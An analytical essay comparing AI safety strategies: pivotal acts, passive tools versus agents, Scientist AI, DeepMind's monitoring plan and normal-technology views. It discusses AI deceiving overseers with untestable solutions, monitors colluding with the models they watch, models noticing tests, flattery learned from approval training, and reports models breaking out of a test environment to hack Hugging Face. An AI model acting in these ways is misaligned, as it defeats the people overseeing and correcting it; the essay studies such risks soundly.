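Yudkowsky hasn't shown that all useful AI is dangerous, and in *AGI Ruin* he doesn't quite claim to. He writes that people keep proposing to use AI only for some task that seems safe. Sometimes, he answers, the task turns out to need dangerous abilities. Even more often, doing it would not stop another developer from destroying the world. A task of this second kind might still be safe and save many lives. For example, an AI that only designed malaria vaccines could be a major medical advance, even though it would not stop that developer.

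The test is so demanding because Yudkowsky assumes that the race between developers will continue. If governments ended the race, nobody would need a pivotal act, and a modest system could be valuable without being able to stop anyone. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint by the major developers would only delay the danger, because weaker groups would catch up unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. He and Soares now urge people to raise the danger directly with political leaders, and they report that officials in Washington have repeatedly been more receptive than they expected. Their argument against modest systems becomes weaker as a treaty becomes more realistic.

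*Aren't AIs just tools?*, also part of the supplement, gives another reason to worry about ordinary products. It argues that AIs become more driven and more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. Longer tasks require more initiative, and customers and investors want systems that can do them. A company might therefore set out to sell a tool and end up selling an agent. This is a reason to expect that companies won't stay below the danger threshold, but it doesn't show that they would have nothing useful to sell if they did.

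### Adding up modest uses

The claim that there are no pivotal weak acts concerns single acts. Many small contributions might together achieve what none could alone, and *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to describe how. Its plan begins with an AI that produces only machine-readable proofs. The owners use it to earn at least $100 billion in fields such as finance and materials science. They spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, persuades people to stop it and helps enforce bans. The post puts the annual budgets of America's National Security Agency and Central Intelligence Agency at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund both for four years.

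A commenter objected that this was really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that a billionaire or a government could supply the money without any AI. The post's author agreed, and admitted to having thought much less about how the agency would actually stop anyone, which is the part Yudkowsky considers impossible for a weak system. Another problem is that the agency would use the AI to attack widely used encryption and find unknown security flaws. A system that can do this has crossed a danger threshold, even if it only writes proofs and all the harm comes from the people who use them.

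Carlsmith has a more plausible version, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Many people and AI systems would each make a small improvement, such as securing computers, watching for AI that has escaped its owners' control, speeding up vaccine production, or helping governments verify that others are keeping an agreement. Each job has its own usefulness threshold, and Carlsmith suggests that helping with negotiations may need less capability than alignment research does. Failure at one job wouldn't ruin the rest, whereas a single pivotal act has to succeed.

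The combined improvements still have to outpace the danger. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps build stronger AI and one in which it helps make stronger AI safe. If the first runs much faster, a thousand safety improvements may arrive too late. A thousand copies of an AI might also be able to do serious harm together even if each is too weak to do it alone, so a workforce of AIs could become dangerous at a lower level of capability than a single AI would.

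### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He warned readers that he was stating most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

Christiano thinks looking for a pivotal act is a mistake. AI that does what its makers intend could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly. It could also take up the opportunities for growth that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit. None of these has to be decisive by itself. He adds that a company powerful enough to shut down all its rivals could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky's plan for the leading developer would therefore create a political danger.

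He also expects AI to become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Systems will first help researchers in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding faults in them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He expects this partly because AI is fast and cheap, so it may transform research while it is still worse than people in many important ways. This is his clearest departure from step 1 of the numbered argument, because the benefit would not require AI to think better than any person.

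Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano answers that either ability could come first, and that developers can influence the order. They can train a system mainly on research, give it research tools and have many copies work together. He also weakly suspects that AI will surpass people more easily at research than at manipulation, because research is so far from what human minds evolved to do.

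Their sharpest disagreement is over whether people can check what such an AI produces. Christiano holds that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment would be clever enough to deceive people, who could not tell a correct solution from a trap. Developers might reject every plan they found a flaw in until the AI produced one too complicated for them to fault. Yudkowsky and Soares add that researchers already disagree about which human plans are bad, although nobody is trying to fool them and they have years to think.

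Some work is easier to check than other work. A computer can verify a proof, and engineers can test a repaired program. But an alignment method may succeed on every weak system and fail on the first one strong enough to resist, and nobody can safely test it on that system. Christiano partly accepts this. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. His reply is therefore more convincing about computer security than about alignment, where Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument.

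Christiano shares several of Yudkowsky's fears in his reply to him. He expects AI to become vastly superhuman and sees a good chance that it will take power from people abruptly. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He expects a period in which AI is useful and not yet catastrophically dangerous, but that period may be short.

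How long people have to use AI that is both safe and useful depends on the speed of progress as well as the distance between the thresholds. In the treaty example, the safe and useful range is 30 points wide. If the capability of the best systems rises by 10 points a year, people have three years, but at 60 points a year they have six months. One comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) describes the main difficulty as stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025), Joe Rogero doubts that this is possible and adds that if such a level did exist, the leading companies would go straight past it in pursuit of more capable systems.

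The computer scientist Boaz Barak is less pessimistic about alignment, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he also argues that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the widespread use of powerful agents. He doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea that an AI scientist could supply. He expects it to require many imperfect layers of protection and a lot of work both before and after companies release their systems. If he is right, much of the research that Christiano hopes AI will speed up will have to happen while powerful agents are already in wide use.

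## The case that limited AI tools are enough

Yudkowsky asks whether a weak system could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. People who defend limited AI would mostly leave that to governments. They argue that if laws hold back the most powerful systems, controllable AI will still provide most of what people want from the technology, including new medicines and faster science.

Advocates of limited AI tools have different limits in mind. A developer can make a system narrow, like AlphaFold, or passive, so that it informs people and leaves the decisions to them. A developer can also build a broad service from many bounded parts, none of which controls the whole. A hospital, for example, might use a program that only reads X-rays, or a general medical adviser that cannot order tests or treatment. It might also use separate programs to read the scan, search the research, draft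 a treatment and check it for drug conflicts before a doctor approves it.

None of these limits is enough to make a system safe. A narrow program that controls a power station can black out a city, and a poisoner can use a passive program to find out which dose to use.

### A planner that does not act

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for passive AI when he criticised the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) for assuming that any AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of that critique, uses the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick a driver into taking it.

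In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a stated aim, given the data they have, but only the agent carries it out. The tool displays the action, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost any software, so they could build an AGI without the instruction to act. He thought this system would have no wishes, so he didn't picture it as a hostile mind in confinement.

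Karnofsky also answered three objections. If an AGI has to improve itself, people can let it do so for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. If it needs more data, it can recommend how to collect them, and people can stop reviewing its recommendations once it has proved reliable. If someone builds an agent anyway to gain power, that person is ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore theories of safe AI too. Karnofsky's remedy for that case is security.

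The answer about data shows how a tool could turn into an agent without anyone deciding it should. Each time people drop a review, the system acts more freely, even if that review was unnecessary. Karnofsky's claim about ordinary software is also too broad. One commenter listed autopilots, pacemakers and trading programs, which act by themselves because waiting for a person would defeat their purpose.

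Autonomy is therefore better treated as a scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels. At the lowest, a program prints what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between branches of a program; at the third, it chooses how to use functions that people have supplied; and at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going. At the top, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". After reviewing research and products, the paper concludes that the risks to people increase as users give up control, and it recommends stopping short of the top level. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so whether companies have already reached that level depends on how tightly the agents are constrained.

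### Services instead of a single mind

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected to the idea that a superintelligence would be a single mind pursuing a goal. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from what AI systems do, which is provide services such as translation or engineering design. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up his idea with the question "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

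Drexler thinks such services could eventually cover nearly every task, because one of them would develop new services. Someone who needed a new kind of bridge inspection could have a system built for it. The collection would then be general, although no single system in it could do everything.

Drexler applies the same idea to Good's intelligence explosion. AI can speed up AI research through many specialised programs, so rapid improvement doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself. He expects such agents to become easier to build but less valuable, because the world would probably already have superintelligent services.

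Drexler also separates what a system knows from what it does. A superhuman translator may need to know a great deal about law, medicine and human relationships to choose the right word, but its job is still to turn one text into another. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with red and blue cars, because developers may be able to keep a system's task narrow even if they can't keep general knowledge out of it.

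Since 2019, companies have only partly followed this path. They sell many bounded services, but often run them all on one general model. A customer-service assistant may have a narrow task and little access to other systems, while the model behind it can also write software and plan a burglary. The assistant is then limited by its instructions and connections, which are much easier to change than the model's abilities.

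### Three overlapping circles

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) draws autonomy, generality and intelligence as three overlapping circles. He argues that systems high in all three are the most dangerous, and that governments should stop developers from building them. A system with only one of these properties is the least worrying. One with two is more useful but riskier, so it needs much more careful management.

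Here is where four real systems would go:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Place on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High | Intelligence only |
| GPT-3 | Low | High | Low | Generality only |
| A Waymo driverless taxi | High | Low | High at driving | Autonomy and intelligence |
| A leading coding agent of 2026 | High | High | High but uneven | At the edge of the centre |

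Coding agents are the hardest to classify. They found the security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs by themselves, and the models that run them can also discuss history or medicine. But Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at essentially every intellectual task, so a model that miscounts coffee mugs does not qualify. A regulator would have to decide how many such failures disqualify a system.

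Aguirre would use liability to discourage companies from building systems high in all three properties. The developer of such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been careless, and executives might face criminal charges. A developer that could show its system was weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary rules on negligence. Licences would add requirements, from notifying the regulator about modest systems to giving numerical safety guarantees for the most capable.

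A hard limit on computation would back up these rules, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> a second for running it. Aguirre admits that this is crude, since computation only roughly indicates capability, which only roughly indicates risk. The limit would also need frequent revision. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training methods improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that takes the full 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today would take only a ninth as many in two years.

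In a footnote, Aguirre makes an exception for an AI expert in virology, which he thinks should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system is in only one circle of the diagram, but a person who wants to start an epidemic can supply the autonomy it lacks. The diagram is therefore a better guide to the danger of losing control of AI than to the danger of people misusing it.

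The essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, explains what Aguirre would build instead. He would allow quite powerful and general tools, provided that people made the important decisions and that any independent action came with a guarantee, meaning a numerical chance of failure and a reason to believe that number. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as an off switch that always works. In 2025 he could point to such proofs only for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped that AI would help with longer ones. AI systems have since produced hundreds of mathematical papers, many with proofs that a computer can check. Finding proofs is now much less of an obstacle, but someone still has to define mathematically what "always works" means for a system connected to the rest of the world.

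### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has the most ambitious plan for a passive system. He wants it to be general and eventually superhuman, and to make it safe by giving it no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part proposes theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

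Bengio and his coauthors suggest three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Researchers could use it to help build superintelligence more safely, so Bengio isn't proposing that people stop at tools forever.

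A prediction can influence the world even if the AI making it has no goal. A forecast that a candidate will lose may keep supporters at home, which would help make the forecast true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen if it didn't exist or affected nothing, so that the forecast leaves out its own influence. Voters could still react to a published forecast, so the researchers would also have the guardrail withhold forecasts that might sway an election.

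Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, where a team has turned the idea into a formal argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) begins with the training data. Because most text on the internet records someone saying something, the method would store the sentence "this herb cures cancer" as a fact about who wrote it and when, leaving open whether the herb works. The predictor then has to explain why people make such claims, and has no incentive to copy them. The same applies to a plea not to die, which an ordinary language model might learn to imitate.

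The other main requirement is that the predictor's training must not depend on what happens after it gives an answer, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers usually reward a chatbot for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter them. Scientist AI's training would reward the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data.

A guardrail would then check each answer before release by comparing the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the chance of some disaster is one in a million if the system stays silent and one in a thousand if it answers. Answering raises the odds about a thousandfold, or by 6.9 on the paper's logarithmic scale. If the operators have set the limit at 2, the system gives no answer.

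Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that would still be dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose, to simplify, that a disaster required 40 such errors and each had a one-in-ten chance of arising by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 40 would be one in 10<sup>40</sup>, and nothing in the training would push the predictor towards them. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause, and a single mistake about how a virus spreads could produce all 40. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous patterns of error are rare. Bengio and colleagues give arguments for this assumption but have not tested it on a working system.

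LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of hidden goals, the only risk the argument covers, but it isn't true of misuse, because a more accurate predictor would also give a terrorist better answers if someone removed the guardrail. LawZero acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

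The work is also at an early stage. The paper lists requirements for the step that sorts facts from claims but provides no finished method, and LawZero has so far only proposed the experiments that would test the argument. Its research page includes experiments on existing language models, such as one showing that they can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity, but these don't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

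### Specialising for performance

Some researchers prefer specialised systems because they expect them to work better. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should give up AGI as its aim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is one of its four authors. The paper argues that even people aren't general. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and whom an ordinary computer can beat easily.

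Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so a person can master only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. Their main argument is that resources are limited. A system that has to fold both proteins and laundry must divide its capacity between them, and learning one task can interfere with another, so they expect it to do worse than a specialist at each.

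AlphaFold supports this argument, but the coding agents that found the flaws in Linux count against it, because their underlying models did expert work without being built for that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues might answer that large general models often specialise internally, with different parts handling different tasks. That would reconcile the theory with this evidence but make it much weaker, since almost any successful general model would then count as a set of specialists.

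The proposal offers little reassurance about safety, because a system that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything could learn to exceed them at hacking. The paper supports the claim that AI doesn't need to be general to be extremely useful, but its ideal system isn't limited in Aguirre's or Drexler's sense.

### The price of waiting

Aguirre admits that relying on AI tools has drawbacks. In *Engineering the future* he writes that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". He also expects tools to displace many workers over a period of years and to make scams and personalised manipulation more effective. Drexler likewise warns that AI services could empower criminals and produce addictive applications.

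Aguirre accepts slower progress mainly because he thinks rushing is a worse mistake than waiting. "Almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits of AGI if people wait until they can build it safely, but everyone could die if they rush and it goes wrong.

Aguirre's "almost everyone" is fair if the wait is short. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so about 600 million, or 7.5 percent of the people alive today, would die during a ten-year wait. After fifty years, around half of today's population would be dead, and the phrase would be fair only if it included people not yet born and they made up most of the total.

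The same figures show how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that a successful superhuman AI would end all death immediately and that tools would save nobody in the meantime, assumptions that strongly favor moving quickly. Counting only people alive now, a ten-year wait is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent would save 800 million lives on average, against at most 600 million lost to the delay. Cutting it from 10 to 5 percent would save only 400 million.

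More realistic assumptions favour waiting. Superhuman AI wouldn't end all death on its first day, and better tools would save some of the 600 million. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct will accept a long delay even for a very small reduction in risk. But a delay that doesn't make AI any safer only leads to more deaths.

These averages also obscure how differently waiting affects people. A healthy twenty-year-old gives up little by waiting ten years, while someone with a fatal illness may lose their life and could reasonably accept a much higher risk. Aguirre replies that cures would be of little use in a world that AI had pushed into war or collapse. That is a good reply to the twenty-year-old, but it gives no reason to wait to someone who will die next year either way.

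The argument from waiting is therefore convincing if the delay is limited and people use it to make AI much safer. It is weaker for Aguirre's proposal, to wait until safety can be guaranteed. Nobody knows when that will be, and if it never happens, people will have given up whatever only AGI could provide.

### Can a tool stay a tool?

Even if tools would be enough, they may not remain tools. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent and let it do the work. The plan could do this without stating it openly, by having people consult the tool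 constantly and always follow its advice.

A commenter replied that people could tell the tool to do one limited task and then stop. Armstrong answered that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still create an agent. Despite the title, his argument doesn't depend on the tool wanting anything, only on a good search for plans and a user who accepts the result. A user who sees "build an agent" on the screen can refuse, which limits his objection to plans that lead to an agent without the user noticing.

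Karnofsky's argument relied on the tool explaining its plans clearly, but a clear summary of a very complicated plan has to leave things out. One commenter on his critique imagined a tool that offers to achieve peace on earth if the user presses Enter. The user does, and two years later everyone is apparently dead.

Drexler replies to part of this worry by distinguishing between two ways of choosing advice. Suppose plan A works 90 percent of the time, but is so dull that only half of clients follow it. Plan B works 60 percent of the time, and everyone follows it because it sounds wonderful. If developers train a system to maximize the share of clients who succeed, it will recommend B, because 60 percent of all clients succeed with B and only 45 percent with A. If they instead train it to judge plans by how well they work when followed, it will recommend A, and making its advice more persuasive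 will no longer improve its score.

This is a sound distinction, and Bengio's consequence invariance takes it further. But Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons, and companies that train chatbots on users' approval are already moving in that direction. His reply also doesn't address honest mistakes. People can sometimes test an answer they don't understand, as when doctors run a trial of a drug whose chemistry baffles them, but they can't run such a trial of a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

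The last objection is that harmless parts may form an agent when someone combines them. Karnofsky's own account shows how easily this can happen, since a planner and a program that carries out whatever it displays together form an agent. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of cooperating AI systems as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

Drexler argues that a collection of services differs in structure from a single agent, and that people can easily disrupt collusion between its parts, but he says the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need more study. Bengio would put any action into separate code that people can inspect, with a predictor checking each step. Aguirre also favours combining parts, as long as people can follow what passes between them.

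All three rely on checks where the parts connect, and these checks take time. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has argued that agents will outcompete tools for reasons like this, so companies will be tempted to remove the checks. Aguirre's liability rules would give companies a reason to keep them, because everyone who contributed to a dangerous system would share responsibility for the harm it did. A company could not defend itself by showing that its own part was harmless. The rules would have much less effect on someone who downloads the parts and connects them at home.

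## The case for building superhuman AI and managing the danger

Aguirre would wait for some of AI's benefits in exchange for safety. Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, thinks people can have most of the benefits and still be safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They point out that safety is easy if it is the only goal, because an AGI that nobody builds can't harm anyone, but they object that people would then lose its benefits.

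Advocates of building superhuman AI cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AGI could give everyone on Earth a standard of living that people in rich countries would consider respectable. This would mean a tenfold increase in the world's output, about as much as it grew between 1820 and 2010. They also hope that AGI will speed up the search for new drugs and tutor children individually. Even before the pandemic, an estimated 57 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text.

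Much of this doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Russell's estimate leaves out ambitious uses such as extending human life, and many ordinary teachers can teach a ten-year-old to read. These benefits depend more on AI being cheap and plentiful than on it being smarter than people. New drugs are a better reason to want superhuman systems. The plan covers AI that is at least as good as the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but it leaves to future work the new risks of superintelligence, the kind of AI that worries Yudkowsky most.

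### Separate causes, separate precautions

DeepMind responds to step 2 of the numbered argument by saying that intelligence alone doesn't cause a disaster. The danger also depends on what a system is trying to do, what it can access and who is using it, and a developer can work on each of these separately. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse, in which a user wants to do damage, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions.

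To prevent misuse, they would test each model for dangerous skills. If a model had such skills, they would monitor its use, restrict those skills to approved users and stop thieves from copying the model. To prevent misalignment, they would first train the model to pursue the right goals, even on work that people can't easily judge. For example, two copies of a model might criticise each other's answers so that each can show a human judge the flaws the other has hidden. In case the training fails, they would treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, limiting its access and having other AI systems monitor it.

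An AI's goals and abilities can vary independently. According to *Monday AI Radar 21*, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as both its most aligned and its most dangerous. But precautions can fail together. If training produces a bad model one time in ten and the monitor misses one bad model in ten, only one model in a hundred will be bad and undetected, provided that the two failures are unrelated. A model clever enough to fool its trainers, however, may fool the monitor in the same way, and a monitor that is a copy of the model may even help it. Shah and colleagues accept that a convincing argument for safety has to account for such collusion.

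Restricting a system's access raises the danger threshold, as in the pharmacy example, but giving the system better goals does not change it. DeepMind expects to pass that threshold. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought developers could still argue that current models were passively safe, but warned that this defence "may stop applying soon". Developers would then have to rely on monitoring, training, or understanding a model well enough to certify it. Shah and colleagues consider the last of these a distant prospect.

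### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would also limit the system itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He therefore proposes systems that mostly specialise in particular problems and have little freedom to act alone. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

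Suleyman's best example is a medical system that solved 85 percent of the diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20 percent for doctors. Despite the name, such a system is narrow, so Drexler and Aguirre might well approve of it.

His other examples are much less contained. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and work, which would be a very general product. He also expects AI to help design batteries, manage power grids and achieve nuclear fusion, a broad range of work even if it all falls under "energy". Suleyman also admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, so Microsoft will be under pressure to loosen its limits.

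### Finding out in time

If DeepMind's precautions don't work, the company needs to find out before anyone is badly hurt. Shah and colleagues propose attacking their own defences. In one kind of test, a team trains or instructs a model to attempt a harmless substitute for a disaster, such as stealing a worthless file, and checks whether the monitors catch it. If the model succeeds, the team learns that the precautions have failed, and no member of the public is harmed.

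Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a real attacker may try harder than the testers did. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. When developers are checking a model's own goals, the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is harder to compensate for.

The plan also relies on AI improving without sudden large jumps. Shah and colleagues found only a few published cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct on a task in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, but only with more than ten times as much training computation. If progress continues like this, precautions will probably begin to fail while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

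However, Shah and colleagues expect progress to be gradual relative to the effort put into it, and don't assume it will be slow. If engineers need three months to repair a fault in their monitoring and a stronger model arrives every six months, they can finish before the next one arrives. If AI takes over AI research and a stronger model arrives every month, three will have arrived by the time the engineers finish. DeepMind's remedy is to give AI more of the safety work, but then people have to trust the AI that does it.

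In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had broken out of a test environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the break-in as documented evidence of a warning sign for loss of control. The institute's 2025 exercises had suggested that monitoring was already well behind what models could do.

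The failure came while the damage was still limited, as one would expect if progress is gradual. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, so the public warning came from the victim. A warning is also of little use unless people have decided in advance how to respond, and Hogan's planners at least said beforehand what would count as losing.

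### The companies' interest

The companies that judge whether the precautions are good enough also sell the product. If superhuman AI succeeds, its developer will keep much of the profit, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It therefore has a reason to judge the precautions adequate sooner than an outsider would. Suleyman rejects talk of a race to AGI, but in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Axios interpreted his announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race.

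Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that companies define AGI in ways that legitimise their business models. They cite a report of leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the term to $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a system could qualify as AGI by being profitable enough. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the companies' precautions, though it doesn't show that the companies are wrong about safety.

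Shah and colleagues reply, much as Yudkowsky did in 2022, that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly writes in issue 458 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that slowing down to give humanity more time would probably be good if it could be done "elegantly", but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development continues at great speed. Anthropic has long argued that cautious developers should be at the front in this situation.

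A cautious company's lead helps only if the company uses it for safety work and doesn't speed up its rivals. Suppose the company is six months ahead and spends all six months on testing. If its products and research have sped its rivals up by a year, people have lost more time than they gained.

Competition may also make the company less cautious. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. Cal Newport, another computer scientist, doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligence, but thinks that trying makes them reckless. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's desperation to make progress on a hacking test.

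Clark's argument suggests a way to judge a company's sincerity. A company that would like to slow down but can't do so alone should support an agreement that binds everyone, including itself.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people who worry about superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without taking control of it. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely.

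Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. A dull president with an army has more power than a brilliant prisoner who knows how to win a war. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one of these tools, so they would compare it with people who use it, and they don't think AI would be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

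In the feared scenario, an AI system's capability gives it power, and that power leads to humans losing control. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so he thinks the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent loss of control by keeping power away from the system. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Kapoor argued that even capable systems can wield power in the real world only if people and institutions make choices that allow it.

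But an AI that is denied power might still gain it by persuading people to hand it over or by breaking through computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that tests of AI persuasion have usually involved only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. If their prediction is wrong, keeping power away from AI will be much harder. The events of 2026 have tested their view on the second risk, computer security.

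### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have time to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make buyers and regulators careful.

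AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment. Even if most organisations adopt AI slowly, the average pace may not matter much. If 99 power companies spend ten years testing an AI system and one connects it tomorrow, that one can still cause a blackout.

For systems already in use, Narayanan and Kapoor reject both trusting the model completely and having a person approve every action. Constant approval removes much of the benefit, and the person can end up approving actions without checking them. They prefer measures such as audits, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what it needs. An agent that pays a company's bills, for example, might be allowed to send known suppliers a total of $5,000 a day. If it went wrong while nobody was watching,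 it could lose no more than that each day. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people already give the fast part to a narrow automatic system and keep control of the rest.

They think competition can encourage such care. Among driverless car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close. They acknowledge that social media companies had less reason to be careful, because the harm their products do is hard to prove. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies have some of the strongest reasons to let machines act quickly and alone.

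### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In May 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They note that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. They also accept that AI might give attackers the advantage for a time, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk.

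Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose trying to keep powerful models out of circulation, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather strengthen the likely targets, for example by paying people who report security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that automated tools have been superhuman at finding software flaws for years and have mainly helped defenders. But a few months may be enough time for a bank to repair its software and far too little for every small hospital to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call governments' record on such defenses "underwhelming".

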